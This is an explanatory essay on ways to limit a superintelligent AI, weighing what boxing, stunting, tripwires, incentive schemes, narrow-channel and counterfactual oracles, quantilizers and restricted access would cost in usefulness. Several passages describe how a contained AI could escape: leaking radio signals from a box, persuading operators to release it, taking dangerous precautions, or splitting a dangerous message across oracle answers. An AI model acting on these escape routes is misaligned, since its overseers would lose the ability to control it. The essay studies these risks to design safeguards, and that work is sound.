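# Limiting Superintelligent AI: What It Would Cost, Whether It Would Hold, and How Societies Have Treated Other Powerful Technologies

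## What does it mean to limit a superintelligent system?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. None exists yet. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers traces the basic argument to Good's article: designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Such a system might be very hard to control. One proposal is to limit it by making it less intelligent, teaching it less, isolating it from the world, or delaying its construction. But the abilities that would make it dangerous are largely the ones that would make it worth building.

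Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much they require. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) require more in *From AGI to ASI*. Their system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Both definitions require breadth, so AlphaFold does not qualify, because it is superhuman only at predicting the shapes of proteins.

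As of December 2026, the leading AI models are far above human level at some kinds of work but still lack the breadth of a superintelligence. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps a day later. Some people wondered whether superintelligence had begun to arrive, according to *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (Euronews, 2026). Other results bear more directly on safety. Genewein and colleagues list among the year's achievements a run in which AI found, validated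 and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. An attacker who found such flaws could use them to break into computers.

### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats controlling such a system as an extreme case of a familiar problem, that of supervising someone hired to act for you. In a 2014 commentary on the book for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher gives the example of a house buyer who cannot easily tell how many houses their agent looked at or how hard the agent bargained. Company owners handle the same problem by paying managers in shares and auditing them. A superintelligence would be far cleverer than the people it worked for, and Bostrom holds that any safeguard has to be in place before the system reaches that level.

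Bostrom divides the safeguards into two families. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals, for instance by giving it rules to follow or by keeping its ambitions small. Capability control restricts what the system can do, whatever its goals are, so it does not depend on anyone getting those goals right. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), who specialize in specifying what software must do, judge in *Superintelligence Safety* that existing methods will most likely suffice for stating capability limits, but that goals would be much harder to state.

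Boxing, one of the four main methods of capability control, means running a system in isolation, with few and narrow channels to the outside world. A simple box would be a computer with no network connection that can answer typed questions only with yes or no. Even this box could leak, because the system might produce radio signals by moving electrons around in its processors. The IEET commentary therefore suggests surrounding the machine with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks those signals.

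Bostrom uses "stunting" to mean limiting a system's intelligence or the information it can reach. Developers could run the system on slow hardware, or give it only facts about a narrow subject such as peptide chemistry. A tripwire shuts the system down automatically when a sign of danger appears. For example, a detector beside an isolated computer might cut the power if it picked up a radio signal. Other tripwires would react to a sudden jump in test scores or a change in how the system represents its own goals.

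Incentives leave the system's abilities alone and arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. In Bostrom's most detailed example, the system values secret strings of digits, which its operators hand over one at a time. Each string is worth 99% of all the reward the system could still collect. Suppose that cooperating gives the system more than a 99% chance of getting the next string, and misbehaving gives it at most a 98% chance. Cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, of the remaining reward from that string alone. Misbehaving is worth at most 0.98, even if getting the string also brought all the other remaining reward, provided that the system gets nothing more once it forfeits a string. A system that maximises expected reward would therefore cooperate, though by a thin margin. It would also have reason to worry that the people holding the strings might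 be dishonest, incompetent or replaced, and Bostrom thinks this worry could lead it to take dangerous precautions.

### Four things a limit can act on

Bostrom's labels sort limits by technique, which makes it hard to work out what each limit would sacrifice. Stunting, for example, includes both running a system on slow hardware, which makes it reason less well, and giving it a library only about peptides, which narrows what it can reason about. Boxing restricts a system's inputs as well as its outputs. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) offers a more useful division for this purpose, separating how well a system reasons, what it knows, and what it can reach or do. One can add a fourth category, which is whether and when anyone builds the system at all.

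Suppose a group of hospitals asks a superintelligent system to design a drug for pancreatic cancer. With no limits, the system reads all the published biology and the hospitals' patient records, picks a protein the tumour depends on, proposes twenty molecules to attack it, orders them from a supplier, directs the laboratory robots that test them, and drafts the plan for a clinical trial.

**Reasoning.** Luuk's definition of intelligence compares two systems that have the same knowledge and computing budget. Each submits a ranked list of proposals, and experiments determine whether each one works. Successes near the top of the list count for at least as much as those lower down, and the system with the higher average score over many tasks is more intelligent. A limit on reasoning would therefore leave the cancer system with the same papers and laboratory but a worse list, in which perhaps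 two of its twenty molecules work instead of eight. It would also be less likely to discover a new poison, though it could still follow a published recipe for a known one.

**Knowledge.** Developers can limit what the system can read under the permissions it starts with. Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who was probably as able as Einstein but had no chance of discovering relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the experiments on light that prompted the theory. Similarly, a cancer system given only peptide chemistry might design elegant peptides but have no information about which protein the tumour needs. Developers could instead withhold something narrower, such as research on dangerous viruses, and leave the cancer literature in. Bostrom doubts that such limits are as secure as they look, because a sufficiently intelligent system might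 infer a lot from an apparently narrow set of facts.

A limit on **reach** restricts the actions a system can carry out. The cancer system might be allowed only to write its twenty molecules to a file, leaving chemists to decide which to make. Its reasoning and knowledge stay intact. The work goes more slowly because each round waits for people, who have to judge molecules whose workings they may not fully understand. A limit on knowledge also depends on a limit on reach. If the system breaks into a database it was not supposed to see, Luuk counts that first as a gain in control, which then gives the system the new knowledge.

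**Existence.** Developers may decide not to build the system, or to wait. Without it, patients depend on human researchers and weaker software for new drugs. This limit, called capability restraint, applies to companies and governments, some of which have received proposals to ban development or control its pace. It partly overlaps with the other limits. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to slowing down research, because they mostly buy time until someone finds a way to use such a system at full strength.

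Luuk combines the first three in a formula for a system's real-world impact, IKC + KC + C, where I, K and C are scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. The first term represents discovery, the second the use of known procedures, and the third the effect of control alone. Setting I to zero removes only the first term, while setting C to zero removes all three. Control is therefore the most effective thing to limit under this formula, but that follows from how Luuk built it, and Luuk supports the construction with plausibility arguments rather than measurements. The formula also applies to good effects as much as bad ones, so a cancer system with no control at all, unable even to print its list, would neither harm nor cure anyone.

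### The dilemma

That last case is an extreme form of a general difficulty. In premises:

1. The benefits that people hope for from a superintelligence come from its exceptional ability.
2. The danger comes from the same ability.
3. So a limit strong enough to remove the danger may remove the benefit as well.

Chalmers concluded that a boxed system which lets no information out "is impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). Bostrom makes a related argument that stunting a system makes it less useful.

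The premise about benefits is hard to deny in general terms, though their size is less certain. Nobody would need a superintelligence to find the pancreatic drug if researchers with ordinary software could find it soon. Genewein and colleagues, who work at a company trying to build such systems, warn that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate. If the benefits were smaller, society would give up less by limiting these systems.

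The premise about danger is less clear, because "the same ability" could mean one general power of reasoning or a set of separate skills. Kaindl and Ferdigg repeat Bostrom's list of what a superintelligence might excel at, which includes long-range planning, manipulating people, breaking into computers and designing new technologies. The cancer system plainly needs to design new technologies and do some planning, but it does not obviously need to manipulate anyone or break into anything. If all of these skills depend on one general power of reasoning, a limit has to restrict them together, but if a system can have some without the others, the conclusion is much weaker.

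One way to contest the dilemma is to argue that the abilities are separable. In Luuk's terms, a system's scores for intelligence, knowledge and control apply to a particular field and kind of goal, and the aim is a system that scores high for making medicines and low for making weapons. AlphaFold shows that a system can have superhuman skill in one part of biology without being skilled at persuasion or hacking, but it doesn't show that a narrow system could run the whole search for a drug. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from work with a general-purpose model, which is some evidence that the largest results now come from general-purpose systems.

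Another reply is that a less intelligent system may still deliver the benefits, but more slowly. Luuk illustrates this with a small model. An agent looks for productive ideas in a pool where a fraction r are productive. It picks a productive idea directly with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of success on each try is β + (1 − β)r. If one idea in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the weaker agent needs nearly five times as many tests. In Luuk's fuller simulations, the weaker agent took between 1.8 and 8.9 times as long to reach the same end point.

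For the cancer drug, that would mean a delay, though some of the wait would happen anyway, since a trial that follows patients for two years takes two years whoever designed the molecule. But a defender of the dilemma would dispute the model's assumption that a weak agent will eventually stumble on every good idea. The model leaves out drugs that no human or modest machine would ever think of, and patients who die during the delay never benefit at all.

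The dilemma also assumes that the limit works, but it may not. A clever system that can talk to its human operators could trick or persuade them into letting it out. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) goes further and proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The result is weaker than the title suggests, because it rules out a checker that works for every program, while an engineer has to contain only one. A limit that fails is worse than the dilemma suggests, because the hospitals have accepted a weaker or slower system and the danger remains. The same is true if the limit holds on their system but another developer builds one without it.

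## Why would limits make such a system less useful?

Suppose a limit works, and the hospitals searching for a pancreatic cancer drug have a superintelligent system that cannot get around it. What they lose depends on which limit they chose. A less capable system will produce worse ideas. A system with a narrow output channel may produce excellent ideas that never reach the chemists. A system built not to search too hard for the best plan will pass over rare brilliant plans along with rare disastrous ones. Even a system with none of these limits would have to withhold some good advice because it would also help attackers.

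### Stunting

Bostrom thinks developers could easily stunt a system too much or too little. According to the IEET commentary on his argument, a system stunted too much is just another piece of "dumb" software, while one stunted too little can overcome its handicap, perhaps by improving itself. The right level, according to *Superintelligence 13*, would leave the system useful but unable to improve itself beyond its developers' control.

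To simplify, suppose ability can be measured on a single scale. If a system needs an ability of 60 to find the cancer drug, and at 70 it could rewrite its own software and become far more able, developers could aim for 65. But if it could rewrite itself at 50, no setting would be both safe and useful. The second case is plausible because finding a drug involves writing software that simulates molecules, and a system that writes much better simulations than any human may also be able to write a better version of itself.

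Developers would not know these numbers in advance. The direct way to find the dangerous level is to build a system that exceeds it, which they are trying to avoid, so they would have to leave a margin for error. If the dangerous level were 70 but their estimate could be off by 15 points, they might stop at 55 and never find the drug, even though a safe and useful setting existed.

Real systems have many abilities, and developers might limit each one to a different degree. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, one participant proposed forbidding a list of subjects, including programming languages, chip design and genetics, and thought the resulting system would make an excellent service robot. Without genetics, though, it would be little use against cancer, which is a disease of the genes. Another participant replied that understanding structured programs is probably part of general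 intelligence, so forbidding it might be impossible. Narrower exclusions might reduce a system's usefulness much less, but they work only if the forbidden subject can be separated from the useful ones.

Limiting a system's information instead of its intelligence raises a similar problem. Bostrom gives three reasons why a superintelligence might learn more from a narrow set of data than its developers intended. The data may imply facts that nobody noticed, they may bear on other fields in ways that nobody yet understands, and the system might work out a lot by reasoning alone. Suppose the hospitals supply only laboratory measurements of peptides. The times of the measurements might reveal when the building is empty, and the pattern of errors might identify the equipment. Developers could delete the times and smooth out the errors, but chemists use both to tell a real effect from a faulty machine.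 The better the system is at drawing inferences, the more data developers have to remove to prevent a particular inference.

Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect that developers will have trouble finding a good limit, and that caution will lead them to make the system less capable than it needs to be. But none of this proves that a system must be dangerously capable to be useful.

### Narrow output channels

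Developers could restrict the system's output rather than its intelligence. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Even a perfectly isolated oracle might persuade its readers to release it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) therefore assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape above everything else, and could get out by sending the right message. They then looked for designs that would be both safe and useful.

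Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of permitted answers. The operators either check that every answer on the list is harmless, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The loss in usefulness can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes or no. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers, so an answer of *b* bits picks one of 2^*b* options.

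Imagine that the hospitals have a catalogue of a billion candidate molecules. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, the oracle needs 30 yes-or-no answers, or 30 bits, to pick out the best one. If the operators trust only messages of up to 5 bits, one message can narrow the catalogue to a thirty-second of its size, which leaves about 31 million molecules to test. If the catalogue also contains an undiscovered nerve agent, the oracle needs 30 bits to identify that too. A narrower channel therefore slows both messages equally, and the operators can treat them differently only by checking the list.

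Thirty bits would name a molecule but would not explain why it works, how to make it or what side effects to expect. The chemists would have to work those out themselves, because even a single page of explanation, with 2,000 characters at the usual 8 bits each, would take 16,000 bits. The chemists would also have to write the catalogue, and the oracle could not pick a molecule missing from it.

Asking more questions to get around the limit can reintroduce the danger. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider operators who trust messages of 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The operators could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half would be safe alone, but the two oracles might give halves that form a dangerous message together. A single oracle that optimized for its total reward over many questions could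 do the same. The operators can avoid this by checking each half and settling its reward before asking for the next.

Under that rule, a limit on bits would slow the drug search. The first 5 bits of a catalogue number mean nothing by themselves, so nobody could check them. The hospitals would have to arrange the catalogue so that they could test each answer, perhaps starting with which of 32 proteins to target. Finding one molecule would take six rounds of 5 bits. If each round took three months in the laboratory, the search would take a year and a half, even if the oracle could have identified the molecule on the first day.

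Checking an oracle's advice can be expensive too. If an oracle recommends one research project from a list and the operators fund only that one, they won't know whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to the difference in results. If the two projects cost the same, half of the budget goes to the randomly chosen one.

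Even a very narrow channel would allow some benefits. A simple program inside the box could check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis and send out a single bit to report that the proof is correct. Mathematicians would know that the hypothesis is true but would learn none of the methods in the proof.

The other design from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the counterfactual oracle, puts no limit on the length of an answer. After the oracle writes its answer, there is a small chance, say 1 in 100, that it goes to an automatic checker and no person ever sees it. The checker waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read the answer. The oracle earns rewards only when no one reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

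This design gives up other things:

- The operators can ask only questions that a machine can check later. They can ask whether a treatment will work, for example, but only if they really do test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden.
- They lose some answers altogether. When an answer stays hidden, they must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, instead of a world that no oracle has influenced. Making hidden answers rarer would reduce the loss, but the oracle learns only from those cases, so it would also learn more slowly.
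- The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. That makes little difference to a question about chemistry, but it can make a large difference to a question about people.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the last problem with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. So if a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. Training reduced the network's error to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but never eliminated the error when people did see them, which are the only cases that would matter to an investor.

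### Limited optimisation

A system can also cause harm by pursuing a badly stated goal too well. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, proposed a remedy called a quantilizer, which looks for a good plan but not the best one.

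A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as the plans a human research team might propose, weighted by how likely the team would be to choose each one. It ranks the plans by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the best fraction *q*, such as the top 1%. Suppose the hospitals ask only for fewer cancer deaths. A system that searched for the best score might give patients another disease that kills them first. A human team would hardly ever propose that, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

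The guarantee comes from a simple fact about probabilities. Throwing out the worst 99% of plans makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely as before, and no plan can gain more than that. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where D(a) is the chance of action *a* under ordinary behaviour and Q(a) is its chance under the quantilizer. Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action does, and adding up over all the actions, gives

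expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour.

Suppose ordinary plans have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the plans' values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The table shows the highest possible chance of catastrophe for several values of *q*, along with the average value of the chosen plan, measured in standard deviations above an ordinary plan.

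| Fraction *q* | Highest chance of catastrophe | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary behaviour) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 4.0 |

Each step down the table multiplies the highest possible risk by ten and adds less value than the step before. If ordinary plans extended patients' lives by 10 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% would extend them by about 18 months. Reducing *q* to 0.01% would add another 4 months, but the highest possible chance of catastrophe would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

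The limit holds back good plans as much as bad ones. If a human team had a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of a cure, a quantilizer with *q* at 1% would have at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of choosing it. The quantilizer would never choose a cure that no human team would think of, yet people hope to get such plans from a superintelligence.

Oracles involve a closely related trade-off. Suppose the operators draw 100 ordinary plans at random and an oracle tells them which is best, which takes fewer than 7 bits. Any given plan is then at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw, because it had only 100 chances to be drawn. The oracle's short message therefore gives the same protection as a quantilizer with *q* at 1%, and nearly the same average gain.

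The guarantee offers little protection when ordinary behaviour is already very harmful, because it only caps harm at a multiple of that level. If human teams had a 1-in-1,000 chance of accidentally releasing a dangerous virus, the cap at *q* = 1% would be 1 in 10. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. A system that ran a 1-in-10,000 risk on each of 10,000 independent choices would have about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers perform badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

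Carey identifies a further gap. Taylor's result assumes that the effects left out of the stated goal are only harmful, and Carey extends it to cases where they can be beneficial up to some fixed amount. If these effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, human behaviour might look harmless on average because rare triumphs cancel out rare disasters. A quantilizer could keep the plans that lead to disasters and discard the ones that lead to triumphs, so its losses have no limit. Carey proves that only pure imitation of the humans carries any guarantee in this case.

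Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games whose stated goals were misleading. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forward was scored on how far it leaned, so a system trained only to raise the score leaned over and fell. In all three games, the quantilizers did better at the real task than the systems trained to maximise the score. But copying human players worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games, and in the hopping game only the quantilizer with the smallest *q* clearly beat copying. These small experiments suggest that a quantilizer can avoid the failures of an extreme optimiser but may not be much more useful than a person.

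### Advice that attackers can also use

A system with no internal limits still has to decide what to tell people. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) begin *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with two requests to the AI model Claude Opus 5.5. When the user asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, the model refused. When the user claimed to be the target and asked what strategies to expect, the model listed several, such as correcting someone in public over small things. A bully could get the same list by claiming to be the target. Mattsson and colleagues ask whether a sufficiently clever AI could avoid this problem by finding advice that helps targets but is useless to bullies.

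In the main model, a defender and an attacker play a game once, and whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the rules and the payoffs, but they may be unable to calculate their best strategies. The AI can, and it publishes advice that both sides can read.

Suppose, for example, that a company has one guard and two warehouses, the first holding $3 million of goods and the second $1 million. A thief will attack one of them and will succeed unless the guard is there. The company's best plan is to guard the first warehouse three quarters of the time, at random. Its expected loss is then $750,000 whichever warehouse the thief attacks, because that is a quarter of $3 million and three quarters of $1 million. A thief who knows this plan can find their own best plan by solving a single equation. The thief should attack the first warehouse a quarter of the time, which guarantees an expected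 haul of $750,000 wherever the guard stands.

Anyone could solve this case by hand. With thousands of warehouses and many ways of guarding them, the hard part is working out which options belong in the best plans. Publishing the best defence reveals this to the attacker, who can see which options it uses and which attacks do best against it. The attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations, which computers can do quickly by dividing the work among many processors. Finding the plans from scratch is probably harder to divide up, although this rests on an unproved conjecture.

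Mattsson and colleagues use this step to prove that an AI cannot have all three of the following properties:

1. It gives the defender enough information to find the best defence in every game.
2. In at least one game, it leaves the attacker without enough information to find the best attack.
3. It gives both sides the same advice, along with everything they need to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and every problem the defender can solve. It also assumes that the payoffs are free of certain exact coincidences, as they are in almost all games. The AI can't tell who is asking, and the defender has no secret, such as a key to decode a private message. Finally, the two sides must be completely opposed. Mattsson and colleagues don't think most real conflicts are like that, but they chose such games because help and harm can be defined precisely in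 them.

The theorem is also less alarming than it might sound. In the warehouse example, a company that follows the advice expects to lose $750,000 no matter how much the thief knows. The published plan does more damage to companies that haven't read it, because without it a thief might have chosen badly against them. The theorem also concerns perfect help in every game, so it doesn't show how much help an AI would have to give up to keep attackers from finding their best plans.

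In a second model, the players can calculate well enough but lack a fact that the AI knows. A treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one of them. A player who finds it alone gets all of it. If both find it, or neither does, each scores half. With no advice, each player averages a half. If the AI told only the defender where to look, the defender would average three quarters. If it told both players, both would search the right place and the defender would be back at a half, so the advice helps the defender only when it is private.

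In other games, an AI can help one side with public information. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the outcome, and in the other two only the attacker's does. Publishing everything leaves the defender's average score at a half, the same as publishing nothing. Publishing the facts only in the first two situations raises it to three quarters, because the attacker can't use them. Similarly, first-aid instructions for burns help victims a great deal and arsonists hardly at all. But computing which facts are best to release can be extremely hard, even in fairly simple security games.

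An AI can also give information away by staying silent. In another of their examples, where the two sides are not completely opposed, a defender may be strong or weak, and the AI knows which. Announcing that a defender is strong deters attackers, so an AI that wants to help will do so whenever it can. Attackers then infer that any defender it says nothing about is weak, and they attack those defenders hard. The defender's average score falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. An AI that could commit in advance to saying nothing would avoid this loss, but it wouldn't help the defender either.

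### Which of these costs are unavoidable?

A narrow channel makes some loss of usefulness unavoidable, since no design can use 5 bits to pick one molecule from a billion. Developers can limit the loss somewhat by choosing which questions to ask. They lose little when the answer is short and easy to check, and a counterfactual oracle can give long answers to questions whose outcomes a machine can measure.

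Taylor proved that no method does better than a quantilizer while keeping expected harm within the same multiple of the harm from ordinary behaviour. Developers who don't know which plans are dangerous therefore can't avoid the trade-off, but they can improve it by learning more. If they could remove enough dangerous plans beforehand to cut the ordinary risk from one in a million to one in 100 million, they could reduce *q* from 1% to 0.01% and still keep the risk to at most 1 in 10,000. MIRI also mentions a version of Taylor's proposal that requires low impact only in a chosen area, which might keep more of the benefit.

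The conflict between helping defenders and not helping attackers is unavoidable when everyone can read the AI's advice and the best attack can be worked out from the best defence. It weakens if the AI can learn who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, or asking follow-up questions that a real target could answer easily, though an attacker could make up a story or behave well for a while. Developers could instead make the advice less precise for everyone, but this would make it less useful to honest users (a "safety tax"), and competition between companies would discourage it.

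Stunting is the least settled case, because nobody has shown how much ability makes a system useful or how much makes it dangerous, and both levels may vary by task. *Superintelligence 13* raises the possibility that a controlled system could be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its users' goals, if people found the right way to work with it.

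## Could limits on scope, knowledge or access keep most of the benefits?

A controlled system has the best chance of being nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one if the limits restrict something other than its intelligence. The hospitals' cancer system could keep its full reasoning ability but have no access to anything outside the laboratory. It could know all about tumours but nothing about computer networks, or answer questions without having goals of its own. Several researchers have proposed designs like these and expect them to lose little usefulness, mostly based on examples. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, built a simulation that makes it possible to compare how much usefulness different limits take away.

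### Limiting control before intelligence

Luuk's formula, IKC + KC + C, describes three pathways to impact: discovery, use of a known procedure, and control alone. A limit on intelligence weakens only the first. Rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm through control alone, with a state they inherited and an economy they did not understand. Luuk would therefore restrict what systems may do and which secrets they can read before considering limits on their intelligence.

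Discovery is also the pathway that people hope will cure cancer, so how much would they lose by using a less intelligent system? In Luuk's small model of the search for ideas, β is the chance that an agent picks a productive idea by skill instead of guessing, and r is the fraction of ideas that are productive. Dividing one agent's chance of success on each test by another's gives the more skilled agent's advantage in speed:

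advantage = [β_high + (1 − β_high) × r] ÷ [β_low + (1 − β_low) × r]

If every idea works, r is 1 and skill makes no difference. As productive ideas become rarer, lucky guesses help less and the more skilled agent's advantage approaches β_high ÷ β_low. A perfect chooser, with β = 1, is 1.8 times as fast as an agent with β = 0.1 when half of the ideas are productive, 5.3 times as fast when one in ten is, and 9.2 times as fast when one in a hundred is, but never more than ten times as fast.

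That ceiling comes from the 0.1 that Luuk assigned to the weaker agent, not from any fact about superintelligence. With 0.001, the ceiling would be a thousand. In the model, the weaker agent's skill also stays the same however rare good ideas become, so it finds the best available idea at least one time in ten whether the pool holds twenty ideas or twenty billion. If human mathematicians chose the right next step that often, the Riemann hypothesis would probably not have remained unsolved for more than 160 years. The real advantage could be far more than tenfold on the hardest problems, where people most want a superintelligence.

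Luuk then tested the formula in a simulation where the pool changes as the agent works. The agent explores 100 yes-or-no hypotheses. The value of each one depends on what the agent has concluded about several others, and some become testable only after the agent has confirmed the ones they build on. Luuk also mixes in useless hypotheses. The agent picks a hypothesis, spends time testing it whatever the result, and keeps the change if it raises the total value. Luuk ran agents with five levels of skill through six scenarios, 100 times each. The times below are the average time an agent took to reach the last improvement it could find, measured in units of one digital test.

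| Scenario | Known at the start | Useless hypotheses per real one | Time per test | Time at skill 0.1 | Time at skill 0.9 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approvals | 10% | 9 | 1 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
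| Physical with approvals | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the two scenarios with approvals, the agent needs permission to test ten hypotheses that open the way to many others. Each of these tests takes 20 times as long as an ordinary one in the digital setting, and 5 times as long in the physical setting. In the digital setting, the approvals cut the skilled agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. They delay both agents, but the skilled agent wasted hardly any time before, so waiting now makes up most of its total time. The skilled agent's advantage reached 82 times against an agent that chose almost entirely at random, so the result depends heavily on which agent it is compared with.

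Luuk presents the drop as good news for safety, since approvals slow a dangerous superintelligence more than they slow anyone else. But the simulation doesn't distinguish a cure from a weapon, so the same numbers also measure lost benefits. In the digital setting, reducing the agent's skill from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the work take 8.6 times as long, while keeping the skill and adding approvals makes it take 4.9 times as long. In the physical setting, the figures are 8.9 and 1.9, so a highly skilled cancer system that had to stop for permission at ten points would finish in about a fifth of the time that a less skilled, unrestricted system would need. For anyone who wants to keep the benefits, this is the best argument in Luuk's paper for limiting an AI's control before limiting its intelligence.

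Luuk also considers the objection that perhaps governments should lower intelligence too, since this slows the agent in every scenario. Luuk replies that nobody can reduce a system's intelligence in time if it improves itself very fast, and that limits on control and knowledge also have time to work if it improves slowly.

Luuk calls the simulation an illustration and admits several gaps that limit how far its results apply to real systems. It has no competing developers, so nobody skips the approvals to finish first. It assumes each test takes a fixed time, although a superintelligence might invent a faster test. It also leaves out discovery by reasoning alone. Luuk answers this last point with the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. Mathematics is an exception, though a theorem gives nobody physical power until someone uses it to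 build something.

The answer is weaker for software, where a test can take a fraction of a second. Luuk accepts that a system could escalate quickly in a purely digital setting, and recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or a second person's approval for critical actions. If every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence would eventually find, these checks would fail too, and Luuk concedes that the only remaining option would be to shape the system's goals.

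### Designs for narrower systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described how separate AI services, each with a bounded task, might produce superintelligent results without a single superintelligent agent. One service might read the cancer literature, another might design molecules and another might plan trials, while people decide how to connect them. Some services would help to develop new ones, so progress could be fast. There would be no unified agent with long-term goals of its own, but the services together might still do nearly everything such an agent could. Drexler still took worries about agents seriously. A forum post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes Drexler as writing that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

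In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would instead forbid artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow very capable but narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and autonomous ones such as auction-bidding bots, which are neither general nor especially clever. He would permit other systems with two of the three properties under careful management. Developers could also join several components into one general and capable system, provided that no component came close to AGI and people could follow how the components worked together. If a system acted by itself, its developers would have to state the probability of failure and justify that estimate, as engineers do for other machines that can kill people.

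In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre judges that "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that medicine already has biologists and chemists, who should get better tools rather than be replaced by a million digital geniuses. He accepts that curing all diseases would take longer and considers this a real drawback, but does not estimate how large it is. He is also cautious about whether people can manage such tools, and is hopeful mainly about those no more powerful than the best systems of early 2025. The leading models are now well past that point, so developers would have to either give up some of their models' current abilities or manage tools that Aguirre was less sure about.

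*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would be general and intelligent but have no goals and very few "affordances", or ways to act on the world. This AI would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The paper argues that an agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances to be dangerous.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and weights each one by how well it fits and how simple it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the hospitals' data equally well. One gives a new molecule a 90% chance of damaging the liver and the other gives it 2%. An ordinary neural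 network might settle on either theory and confidently report its estimate. The Scientist AI would average the two and answer 46%, so the chemists would know that the risk is still uncertain.

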